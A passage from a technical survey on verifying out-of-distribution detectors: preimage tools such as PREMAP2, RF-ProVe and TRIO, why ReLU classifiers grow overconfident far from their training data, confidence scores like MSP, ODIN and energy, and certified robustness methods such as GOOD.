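The earlier caution about rounding also applies to these certificates. Zhang and colleagues prove containment for exact arithmetic, and neither they nor Björklund and colleagues discuss floating-point errors. For an under-approximation, a safety margin on the logit gap would have to be positive instead of negative.

### Patches on traffic signs

The image experiments test robustness rather than OOD detection. Björklund and colleagues took 32×32-pixel colour images of traffic signs and placed a rectangular patch, from 3×3 to 6×6 pixels in size, at random on each one. Every pixel in the patch could take any colour, and the rest of the image stayed fixed. The preimage is the set of all patches that leave the classification correct.

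They used a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons and a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. They compared PREMAP2 with PREMAP, which they adapted to handle convolutions, and with ProbSpec, a tool by Boetius, Leue and Sutter that splits only on inputs. Each tool had ten minutes per image. The table gives the share of cases in which each tool reached its target. A case counts as hard if at least one tool had to split the domain.

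| Tool | Fully connected, under-approximation | Convolutional, under-approximation | Convolutional, under-approximation, hard cases | Convolutional, over-approximation, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP2 | 85% | 70% | 68% | 50% |
| PREMAP | 50% | 36% | 30% | 0% |
| ProbSpec | 29% | 13% | 5% | 0% |

Over all cases, the over-approximations look much easier, with 89% to 94% completed on the convolutional network. Most of those were trivial, because if the network classifies more than 91% of the possible patches correctly, the set of all patches is already an over-approximation with a ratio below 1.1.

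The convolutional network has fewer parameters but is harder because it has far more neurons. Its first layer alone has 28,800 ReLUs, compared with 900 in the whole fully connected network. Björklund and colleagues expected ProbSpec to do badly here, since input splitting scales poorly with the number of inputs.

PREMAP2 is clearly the best of the three on this task, but it failed to reach the target for 30% of the patches on a small convolutional network. The patches were also small. With three colour values per pixel, the experiments varied only 27 to 108 of the 3,072 values in an image.

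### From a patch to a whole image

To bound an image detector's accepted set, a tool would have to let all 3,072 input values vary over their full range. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Björklund and colleagues tried this.

In the closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues used images of handwritten digits and varied all 784 pixels, but only slightly. When each pixel could change by up to 0.06, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), they needed 2 polytopes and about 3 seconds to cover at least 75% of the preimage. With changes of up to 0.09, they needed 563 polytopes and 366 seconds. Raising the limit from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of the domain by $(7/6)^{784}$, or about $10^{52}$. If each pixel could take any brightness, the domain would have more than $10^{580}$ times the volume of the largest of these.

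Exact computation isn't feasible at this size. Zhang and colleagues ran an exact method on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks with four inputs and 21 hidden neurons, and it took an average of one hour and 46 minutes. PREMAP approximated the same preimages in about 11 seconds from inside and 1 second from outside. The #P-hardness result concerns the worst case, so a particular image detector might still have a simple preimage. But a tool would have to find it, and the patch experiments show that a search can easily use up ten minutes.

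The approximation ratio is also misleading at this size. Small errors multiply across dimensions, so an over-approximation can be nearly exact for every pixel and still have a very large ratio. A box that is 5% too wide along each of 3,072 sides has a ratio of $1.05^{3072}$, or about $10^{65}$. To bring the ratio down to 1.1, the sides could be only 0.003% too long on average. For a box that covers the full range of brightness, that is less than a hundredth of one step of an 8-bit pixel.

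The ratio may even be impossible to estimate. Counting accepted samples to estimate the preimage's volume works for the traffic signs, where the network classifies most patches correctly. But an image with all 3,072 values chosen at random looks like static, and a good detector should reject nearly all static. If it accepts a fraction of $10^{-100}$ of the domain, no feasible sample will contain an accepted image, and the tool would divide by zero. When PREMAP2 computes an under-approximation, it can also discard a piece that contains no accepted samples, so it might return an empty set, which would be valid but useless.

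A good ratio can be just as misleading. Suppose a faulty detector accepts real photographs and a much larger region of static. An under-approximation with a ratio of 0.9 could contain only static.

### Probability instead of volume

PREMAP2 lets the user give each input $x$ a weight $w(x)$, so that likely or important inputs count for more. The weights affect the estimated ratio, the choice of the next split and the tuning of the bounds, but not the proof of containment. In one test on a dark image, Björklund and colleagues gave less weight to patches with pixels brighter than any in the original, because a camera would be less likely to record such patches.

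The points themselves still come from a uniform distribution. If a few of them carry most of the weight, the estimate really depends on those few. The effective sample size measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_x w(x)\right)^2}{\sum_x w(x)^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of points when all the weights are equal, and 1 when one point has all the weight. Björklund and colleagues suggest treating the estimate as unreliable when the effective sample size is below about 1% of the actual sample size. For the patches on the dark image, it was at least 30%.

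They also weighted samples for a network with only two hidden neurons that predicts whether a person has a high income. PREMAP2 split both neurons, so its polytopes were the exact preimage, but this did not guarantee a precise estimate of the preimage's probability. The estimated share of women that the network predicted to have a high income was 0.584, with a standard deviation of 0.026 between runs. It varied because the effective sample size was only a few percent of the actual one. ProbSpec gave the same bounds on every run, 0.564 and 0.574.

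Whole images would make this much worse. If the weight is a product of independent weights for each of the 3,072 values, the effective share of the sample is the product of the shares for each value. Even if each value's weights were close enough to uniform to preserve 99% of the effective sample size, all of them together would preserve only $0.99^{3072}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-14}$.

A designer who has a set of familiar images can avoid weights altogether by checking whether images not used for training fall inside the polytopes. If 900 out of 1,000 fall inside the under-approximation, the tool has certified that the detector accepts roughly 90% of familiar data, whatever the volumes are. But this check would not show how much else the detector accepts.

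### Trading proof for confidence

Marzari and colleagues give up the strict guarantee to gain speed. Their tool, RF-ProVe, runs the network on 20,000 random inputs, without examining its internals, and trains a random forest on the results. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which divides the domain into boxes by comparing single coordinates with thresholds. RF-ProVe collects the boxes in which the network accepted every sample, then tests them with new samples.

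The test is simple. If the network accepts less than a fraction $R$ of a box's volume, the chance that it accepts all of $n$ random points from the box is less than $R^n$. Setting $R^n = \delta$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}.$$

Marzari and colleagues chose $R = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.001$, which requires 1,379 points per box. A box where more than 0.5% of inputs are rejected then has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. The number of points does not depend on the number of dimensions, which is an advantage over bound propagation.

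That chance applies to each box separately, so some bad boxes may pass if RF-ProVe tests many. Lowering $\delta$ fixes this with little extra computation. With $\delta$ at one in a million, the test needs 2,757 points per box, and the chance that any bad box passes in 1,000 tests is at most 0.1%.

One test used a controller with eight inputs that steers one aircraft into formation with another. RF-ProVe covered 90% of the preimage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, while PREMAP covered 79% with 1,002 polytopes in 656 seconds. About 0.3% of the volume of RF-ProVe's boxes lay outside the preimage, compared with 3.4% when Marzari and colleagues left out the second round of sampling.

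An error of 0.3% is small for many purposes, but the location of the wrong inputs is unknown. They could all lie in one corner, which matters for proving that a detector accepts nothing in some region. As the number of dimensions grows, a region with the same fraction of the volume can also span more of each side. A smaller box that spans 99% of every side of a 3,072-dimensional box has only $4 \times 10^{-14}$ of its volume, so a detector could misclassify every input in it and still pass the test almost every time.

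RF-ProVe also has a theoretical guarantee on how much of the preimage it covers, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. If the preimage consists of boxes whose sides are at least $k$ times the finest resolution of the trees, the guaranteed coverage is $\left(\frac{k-2}{k}\right)^N$ for $N$ inputs. With $k = 20$, that is 81% for two inputs, 43% for eight, and about $10^{-141}$ for 3,072. The guarantee also assumes far more training samples than the experiments used. At the resolution that Marzari and colleagues chose, eight inputs would require more than $10^{15}$ samples. The 90% above is therefore estimated directly from samples rather than derived from the theorem.

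Marzari and colleagues did not test images. They argue that boxes in pixel space are hard to interpret, and that the methods they compared already struggle with eight inputs.

A follow-up, *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, uses a similar method but avoids the problem of wrong inputs. It trains a network to mark the safe states of a robot or vehicle. Random forests find regions where the network is probably wrong, and the training procedure checks each state from those regions before using it as a correction. A formal verifier then provides the final proof. An OOD detector with an outlier class could use the same approach, with the forests finding accepted regions far from the familiar data.

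### A model with its preimage built in

All these tools start with a finished network and try to recover its preimage. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, instead designed a model, TRIO, whose preimages are easy to write down. Its output is

$$F(x) = \min_{r = 1, \dots, Q} \left[\, \beta_r + \phi_r\big(d_r(x)\big) \right], \qquad d_r(x) = \sqrt{(x - c_r)^\top A_r (x - c_r)}.$$

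Each of the $Q$ components has a centre $c_r$, and $d_r(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to that centre, with the matrix $A_r$ scaling some directions more than others. The function $\phi_r$, which can be a neural network, starts at zero and always increases with distance. The component's lowest value is $\beta_r$. Training sets $c_r$, $A_r$, $\phi_r$ and $\beta_r$.

The preimage of all inputs with $F(x) \le g$ is a union of at most $Q$ ellipsoids. $F$ is a minimum over components, so $F(x)$ is at most $g$ exactly when at least one component is. Since $\phi_r$ always increases, component $r$ is at most $g$ exactly when $x$ is within distance $\phi_r^{-1}(g - \beta_r)$ of $c_r$. The inputs within that distance form an ellipsoid, and $\phi_r$ affects only its radius, however complicated $\phi_r$ is.

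For example, let $x$ be a single number, with centres at −1 and 1, $\phi_r(d) = d^2$ for both components, and lowest values of 0 and 0.2. For $g = 0.25$, the radii are $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$ and $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$. Without any splitting or sampling, this gives the exact preimage, which is the union of the intervals from −1.5 to −0.5 and from about 0.78 to 1.22.

Hess and Feuerriegel compared TRIO with PREMAP2 on a two-dimensional test function whose low values form several separate regions. They scored each result by dividing the area of its overlap with the true region by the area of the union of the two. TRIO scored 0.96 in 0.01 seconds. PREMAP2, run on an ordinary network trained on the same function, scored 0.80 in 228 seconds. The two methods were timed on different problems, because TRIO can only produce the preimage of a TRIO model. Someone who already has a detector would have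 to replace it to use TRIO.

As Hess and Feuerriegel point out, "exact" again refers to the trained model. The difference between 0.96 and 1 is the model's error in learning the function. They also prove that TRIO can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed domain, but it may need an enormous number of components. For functions of limited steepness, the guaranteed error with $Q$ components and $d$ inputs shrinks in proportion to $Q^{-1/d}$. Halving it takes four times as many components with two inputs, and $2^{3072}$ times as many with 3,072. An easy function might need far fewer components.

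Their main experiments cover mathematical functions and a power grid, not images or OOD detection. The model's shape would still suit the two-cluster problem. If low values of $F$ meant "familiar", the accepted set would be a union of ellipsoids, which could surround the clusters. Every ellipsoid is finite, so the detector could not accept inputs arbitrarily far from all the ellipsoids' centres.

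## Confidence scores far from the training data

An ordinary ReLU classifier usually accepts an unbounded set of inputs, unlike TRIO, whose ellipsoids all have a finite size. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the classifier's confidence approaches 100% along almost every straight line from the origin. A detector that accepts confident predictions therefore accepts inputs at any distance from its training data. A preimage can reveal this, but only if it is computed over a domain that extends far enough from the training data.

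### What three confidence scores accept

With two classes, a threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is equivalent to a threshold on the gap between the two logits. The detector rejects inputs in a band around the decision boundary, where the logits are close, and accepts all inputs on either side of the band.

ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, changes MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, and it first nudges the input in the direction that raises the score:

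$$S_T(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{y_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j(x)/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x \ln S_T(x)\big).$$

The detector accepts $x$ when $S_T(\tilde{x})$ is above the threshold. The nudge helps because it can raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones.

With two classes, changing the temperature alone doesn't affect which inputs are flagged once the designer resets the threshold, because the score still depends only on the gap between the logits. With more classes, it can change the ranking. Logits of 3, 0 and 0 have a higher MSP than logits of 6, 5 and 0 (0.91 against 0.73), but at a temperature of 1,000 the second set scores slightly higher. This is because a high temperature roughly compares the largest logit with the average logit, so a large second logit matters less.

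The nudge makes ODIN's accepted set hard for preimage tools to handle, because the direction of the nudge can change abruptly from one input to the next. But the nudge moves each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$. A tool could therefore over-approximate the accepted set by widening the input domain by $\varepsilon$ on every side, over-approximating the inputs there that pass without the nudge, and padding the result by $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate.

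The third score uses the overall size of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as

$$E(x) = -T \ln \sum_k e^{y_k(x)/T}$$

and accept the input when $-E(x)$ is above a threshold $\tau$. They normally set $T = 1$. The cat-and-dog classifier gave the same MSP of 0.88 for logits of 2 and 0 as for logits of −8 and −10. The negative energies are 2.13 and −7.87, so this score can flag an airplane that lowers both logits by ten.

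At $T = 1$, the two scores are related by $\ln(\text{MSP}) = \max_k y_k + E(x)$. MSP therefore subtracts out the largest logit. Liu and colleagues argue that this logit is useful information because it tends to be higher for familiar inputs.

An energy threshold is a nonlinear condition on the logits, but it is easy to bound with linear ones. With $K$ classes, the negative energy lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus $\ln K$. A detector that accepts inputs whose negative energy exceeds $\tau$ therefore accepts an input if any logit exceeds $\tau$ and rejects it if no logit exceeds $\tau - \ln K$. For ten classes, these two cutoffs differ by only about 2.3.

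### Why confidence rises along almost every ray

The proof of the theorem starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many polytopes. On each polytope, every logit is affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

Now start at the origin and move outwards through an input $x$, visiting $\alpha x$ for larger and larger $\alpha$. A polytope is convex, so a ray that has left one can never come back to it. With finitely many polytopes available, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there for good. From then on, the logits are

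$$y_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ no longer change. The class with the largest slope $v_k \cdot x$ pulls away from every other class at a constant rate, and softmax turns a growing gap into a probability that tends to 1.

Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap equal to 0.5 times the distance from the origin. Its confidence is 0.73 at a distance of 2, 0.993 at 10, and 0.99995 at 20. If all the training data lie within a distance of 2, the network's highest confidence scores are for inputs unlike any in its training set.

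For any MSP threshold below 1, the accepted set is therefore unbounded. Beyond some distance, almost every ray lies entirely inside it, so as the designer enlarges the domain in all directions, the accepted share of its volume approaches 100%.

The word "almost" excludes rays on which two classes tie for the largest slope. The theorem also assumes that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any polytope. This would fail if, for example, all the logits became constant far from the training data. Hein and colleagues thought this very unlikely in a normally trained network and did not know how to make training enforce it.

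Some architectures avoid the problem. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values separately for each input, keeps the later logits bounded. Confidence then can't get arbitrarily close to 1, although it could still level off at 0.99. Batch normalisation doesn't bound the logits because it uses fixed statistics from the training data.

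Temperature scaling does not help either, because it divides every gap between logits by a constant, and a gap that grows without limit still does so when divided by a constant. ODIN even perturbs the input in the direction that raises confidence.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to the energy score. Far along a ray, the negative energy follows the largest logit. If that logit rises, an energy-based detector eventually accepts the input. If all the logits fall at different rates, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) tends to 1, but the negative energy falls and the detector rejects the input. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that all the logits fall.

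### Models whose confidence fades with distance

Not every classifier behaves this way. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$y_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}.$$

Far from all the training points, every bump is close to zero, so all the logits are too. The $K$ classes then have nearly equal probabilities of $1/K$. Hein and colleagues prove that each probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if the distance $r$ to the nearest training point satisfies

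$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln\!\left(\frac{B}{\ln(1 + K\epsilon)}\right),$$

where $B$ is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With two classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $B = 10$, the confidence is at most 0.55 for every input more than about 2.16 from all the training data. Any MSP threshold above 0.55 then gives a bounded accepted set, with no need for a verification tool to prove it.

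Another approach keeps the ReLU network but accounts for uncertainty about its weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the overconfidence mainly to training a single best value for each weight. Averaging predictions over a distribution of plausible weights reduces the overconfidence, because these predictions differ more as inputs get farther from the training data.

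This prevents certainty, but the confidence may still be high. If the average logit gap is 0.5 times the distance and its standard deviation is 0.2 times the distance, the confidence of a two-class network levels off at about 0.98 under a standard approximation. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes more generally that the limit is below 1, but not necessarily the even split that an input far from all data should get. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) describes a classifier combined with a separate detector whose confidence provably falls far from the data.

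### The limited range of images

The theorem requires an unbounded input space, but pixels have a minimum and a maximum value, so Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't apply directly to images. To test how much this matters, they multiplied the pixel values of random noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident.

The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the enlarged images had pixel values outside the allowed range, so the researchers also tested versions with those values clipped. After clipping, the digit network was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the images, and the CIFAR-10 network on 99.9%.

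When uniform noise is multiplied by 10 and then clipped, about 90% of its values end up at the maximum. The resulting images lie in the corners and along the edges of the box of valid pixel values, where there are few photographs, and a preimage over the full box would have to include them. The limited pixel range restricts how far an image can be from the training data, but the box is large enough for the same overconfidence to occur inside it.

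### When the outlier class loses

The theorem applies to the two-cluster detector as it does to any other ReLU classifier, even though the detector has a third logit for unfamiliar inputs. Far along almost any ray, one of the three classes has a probability close to 1, and it may not be the outlier class. If a familiar class's logit has the largest slope along the ray, Kotha and colleagues' rule of comparing $\max(y_0, y_1)$ with $y_2$ accepts every input beyond some distance.

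All the outliers used in training came from the square between −2 and 2 on each axis, so the network had no training examples outside it. Both published preimages cover that same square, so they can't show whether the detector accepts points beyond it.

Rashid and colleagues tested how outlier classes behave far from the training data. They made one set of inputs by multiplying noise images by 10,000, and another by moving 10,000 units from a noise image in a random direction. They measured the FPR@95 of several detectors, averaged over five training runs.

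On CIFAR-10, the detector with an ordinary outlier class accepted 20% of the first set and 40% of the second, with error bars of 20 and 24.5 percentage points. These figures would result if it accepted everything in one of the five runs for the first set and in two for the second, and nothing in the others. Which class scored highest far from the training data seems to have depended on chance differences between training runs. On handwritten digits, the same type of detector accepted none of the scaled noise but 99.9% of the inputs in random directions, so passing one test far from the training data is weak evidence of passing another.

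### A logit that grows faster than the others

PreLoad, the remedy from Rashid and colleagues, changes the formula for the outlier logit. Let $G(x)$ be the features in the network's last hidden layer. Each familiar logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, as usual. The outlier logit uses their squares:

$$y_{\text{out}}(x) = \sum_i w_i\, G_i(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_i > 0.$$

If the features grow with distance, the familiar logits grow at most in proportion to them, while the outlier logit grows with their square and eventually becomes the largest. For example, suppose a network has a single feature $g$, a familiar logit of $g$ and an outlier logit of $0.1g^2 - 3$. At $g = 5$, the familiar logit is 5 and the outlier logit is −0.5. The outlier logit is larger for all $g$ above about 12.4.

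Two theorems apply to this design. The first covers any network and shows that the probability of a familiar class can't tend to 1 along a ray. The second covers ReLU networks and shows that, under a condition on the weights, the outlier class eventually becomes the most probable along almost every ray. The proof of the second theorem needs only one feature that keeps growing. If every feature levels off instead, the outlier logit does too, and a familiar class could keep a probability of, say, 0.99.

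Neither theorem gives the distance at which the outlier class starts to score highest. If the weight in the example were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the familiar class would score higher until $g$ reached about 1,003. A preimage tool could look for the crossing point in a trained network. It would need linear bounds for the squares, which are easy to supply because a chord lies above the curve between its endpoints and a tangent lies below it.

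In the experiments, PreLoad accepted none of the far-away inputs on any of the five image datasets. A standard network accepted at least 99.4% of them. A network fine-tuned with the energy-based loss from Liu and colleagues accepted all of them in eight of the ten tests.

A detector can perform well far from the training data and still do badly on ordinary unfamiliar images. One that fits Gaussian distributions to the hidden features also had a perfect record on far-away inputs, but it accepted 38% of more realistic test images on CIFAR-10. PreLoad accepted 6.0% of those images and the ordinary outlier class accepted 5.7%, probably mainly because both had trained on 300,000 outlier images. PreLoad's squared features fix its behaviour far from the training data.

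### How the domain limits a preimage

The one-dimensional detector from earlier shows how a preimage can miss the problem. It accepted inputs whose score, $1 - |x|$, was at least 0.5. Now add two more neurons, so that the score becomes

$$1 - |x| + 2\max(0,\, x - 3) + 2\max(0,\, -x - 3).$$

Between −3 and 3 the new terms are zero, so the detector still accepts the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. Outside that range the score is $|x| - 5$, which rises with distance from zero and reaches 0.5 again at $|x| = 5.5$. The detector therefore also accepts every input with $|x| \ge 5.5$.

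| Domain | Exact preimage | Share of the domain accepted |
|---|---|---|
| −5 to 5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 10% |
| −10 to 10 | −10 to −5.5, −0.5 to 0.5, and 5.5 to 10 | 50% |
| −100 to 100 | −100 to −5.5, −0.5 to 0.5, and 5.5 to 100 | 95% |

Neither a million test points between −5 and 5 nor an exact preimage over that interval would reveal the fault. Extending the domain to 10 exposes the two outer pieces. A tool that computes only an over-approximation could not rule them out, and running the network on one point, such as $x = 8$, where the score is 3, would confirm the fault.

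In this example, random testing over the wider domain would work just as well, since half of it is accepted. Computing the set helps more when the faulty region is small. A two-dimensional detector might give its outlier class the highest score everywhere far from the training data except in a wedge one degree wide. Testing 200 points in random directions would then have a 57% chance of missing the wedge completely, while an over-approximation of the set would always include it.

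A larger box still leaves points outside it, but a ReLU network can be examined at all distances at once. Setting every constant term in the network to zero gives a simplified network whose output at $x$ is the slope of the real network's output far along the ray through $x$. In the example, the simplified network is $-|x| + 2|x| = |x|$. This is positive in both directions, so the real score eventually rises above any threshold.

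A verifier could apply this idea to the two-cluster detector by bounding the simplified logit gap along the four edges of a square around the origin. If the gap is negative everywhere on the edges, the real detector rejects every input beyond some distance from the origin. The published experiments do not include this check.

A simpler safeguard is to reject any input outside the verified domain before it reaches the network. For the two-cluster detector, this takes four comparisons, and the preimage over the square then covers every input the whole system can accept. Pixel values in image files already have a fixed range. For measurements such as temperatures or prices, the designer has to choose the range, and a range based only on the training data could exclude rare but legitimate values.

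### Training on noise images

Hein and colleagues also tried to reduce overconfidence on images within the valid pixel range. Their first method, CEDA, fills half of each training batch with noise images and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. These images are either random pixels or training images with their pixels shuffled, both slightly blurred. Their second method, ACET, searches near each noise image for the image on which the network is most confident, and trains on that one instead.

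The results for CIFAR-10, given here as FPR@95, show what each method achieved in 2018:

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 81.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 78.3% | 14.6% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of 100 other classes) | 71.5% | 72.0% | 71.1% |

CEDA lowered the network's confidence on noise images, but the network remained highly confident on some images close to them. Ordinary testing on noise would not have revealed these. ACET removed most of them, although its search does not prove that none remain. Certified bounds on confidence near known outliers require other methods. Neither method made much difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training data than noise does.

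The theorem also applies to ACET, because its network still uses ReLUs. The median factor by which noise had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. ACET helped more inside the pixel range, where the share of clipped images with more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, though only to about half for the network trained on house numbers.

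### Results on current benchmarks

Standard image benchmarks contain only valid images, so they don't measure how confidence scores behave very far from the training data. They divide unfamiliar images into near-OOD sets, which resemble the training data, and far-OOD sets, which resemble it less. Even the far-OOD images are well within the range of valid pixel values.

The newer scores made large gains in their original papers. ODIN reduced the FPR@95 of a CIFAR-10 network from 34.7% to 4.3% on crops of unfamiliar photographs. Liang and colleagues tuned its settings on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar test set, but reported that the choice of tuning images seemed not to matter. The energy score reduced the average FPR@95 over six test sets from 51% to 33%, but raised the average AUROC only from 0.91 to 0.92.

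Those gains mostly disappear on the common OpenOOD benchmark. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) lists these AUROC values:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 |

ODIN is worse than plain MSP in three of the four columns, and the energy score is at most two points better than MSP. But *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) tested a different CIFAR-10 network on six sets of unfamiliar images, and ODIN's FPR@95 was 29%, compared with 58% for MSP.

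On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best results come from detectors that adjust the last hidden layer before computing an energy score. One of these, SCALE, multiplies the features by a factor that depends on the input. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) gives figures for a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. On far-OOD images, these average to an FPR@95 of 17% for SCALE and 51% for MSP. On near-OOD images, the averages are 60% and 66%, so even SCALE accepts most near-OOD images.

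SCALE's advantage also depends on the network. In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) tested the same kinds of score on Swin-B, a transformer image model. The table compares the Swin-B FPR@95 values with those reported for a ResNet-50 in *Catalyst*. The ResNet-50 figures are averages over four sets of unfamiliar images and the Swin-B figures over five.

| Score | ResNet-50 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
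| MSP | 65% | 61% |
| ODIN | 56% | 86% |
| Energy | 57% | 78% |
| SCALE | 22% | 98% |

SCALE's AUROC on Swin-B was 0.29, far below chance, so it usually rated the unfamiliar image as more familiar than the familiar one. Swin-B's layer normalisation keeps its logits bounded however far an input is from the training data, but this evidently did not make its confidence reliable for detecting ordinary unfamiliar images.

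Detector performance depends on the training method even when the architecture is fixed. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, applied 21 detectors to 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in different ways. SCALE had the best average rank and MSP was among the weaker methods, but no detector was best for every version. The particular pairing of detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did separately.

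MSP probably performs poorly because it partly measures how hard an image is to classify, so it tends to flag difficult familiar images along with unfamiliar ones. In the same experiments, its average AUROC was 0.91 when the familiar images were ones the network classified correctly, and 0.68 when they were ones it got wrong. GRAM, a detector based on statistics from many hidden layers, scored 0.90 in both cases.

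## Certified low confidence around known outliers

The search that Hein and colleagues use in ACET can miss the image with the highest confidence. Two later methods, GOOD and ProoD, instead calculate a provable upper bound on the classifier's confidence over a ball of inputs around a known outlier. If the bound is no higher than the detector's threshold, the ball contains no accepted input.

The ball contains every valid image whose pixel values are each within a radius $\varepsilon$ of the outlier's. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.01 is about two and a half steps of an 8-bit pixel, which is hardly visible.

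### How small changes get outliers accepted

An attacker who knows the network can compute which pixel changes raise its score. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps in that direction and moves the image back into the ball whenever it leaves. Stepping in the opposite direction lowers the scores of familiar images until the detector flags them.

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, ran this attack on the detectors of the time with a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, and the AUROC values are averages over eight sets of unfamiliar images:

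| Detector | No attack | Attack on unfamiliar images | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, MSP | 0.975 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Vision transformer, distance between features | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ALOE, MSP | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The two transformers had no defence against adversarial attacks. ALOE trains on attacked versions of both in-distribution and outlier images. ATD, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues built themselves, does the same and also trains on artificial outliers from a generator network.

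Some earlier defences had looked stronger because researchers attacked the classifier's label instead of the detector's score. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.813 for the OSAD defence under an attack on the label and 0.544 under an attack on the score. The more recent *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals from one classifier and reports the best average AUROC among 15 detectors, but its protocol was non-adaptive, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who targets TriScore itself.

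Even an attack on the right score gives only a lower bound on how bad the worst case is. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) retested ATOM, a defence whose developers had reported near-perfect detection under attack at a radius of 8/255. With better attacks and a smaller radius of 0.01, its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 fell from 0.937 to 0.144.

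### Intervals instead of attacks

GOOD, short for Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection, comes from Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*. It uses interval bound propagation, which gives every neuron a lowest and a highest possible value. If a layer's inputs lie between $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$, its values before the ReLU lie between

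$$\underline{z} = W^{+}\underline{x} + W^{-}\overline{x} + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad \overline{z} = W^{+}\overline{x} + W^{-}\underline{x} + b,$$

where $W^{+}$ contains the positive weights and $W^{-}$ the negative ones. Applying the ReLU to both ends gives the interval for the next layer. The whole calculation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

The intervals are always valid but can be loose, because they don't account for how neurons depend on each other. Suppose two inputs each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and two neurons compute $2x_1 - x_2$ and $1 - 2x_1 + x_2$. Both neurons have the interval [0.2, 0.8]. Their sum is always 1 because the input terms cancel, but adding the intervals gives [0.4, 1.6]. The linear bounds that INVPROP uses would preserve this cancellation.

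For the confidence bound, GOOD needs an upper limit $D_{kl}$ on the gap $y_k - y_l$ between every pair of logits over the ball. It then follows from the softmax formula that

$$\text{confidence} \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l} e^{-D_{kl}}}, \qquad D_{kk} = 0.$$

With ten classes, if no gap exceeds 1, confidence is at most $1/(1 + 9e^{-1})$, or about 23%. If gaps can be as large as 5, the bound rises to 94%, which is nearly useless.

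An ordinary network has such loose intervals that its bounds are close to 100%. GOOD therefore trains the network to make them small. For each training outlier it takes the largest limit, $D$, and adds the loss

$$\ln\!\left(\frac{D^2}{2} + 1\right).$$

The logarithm limits the loss when $D$ is very large, as it can be early in training. A $D$ of 1,000 gives a loss of only about 13, so it doesn't outweigh the ordinary classification loss on familiar images. Bitterwolf and colleagues also increase the radius gradually, since training could otherwise collapse to predicting equal probabilities for every input.

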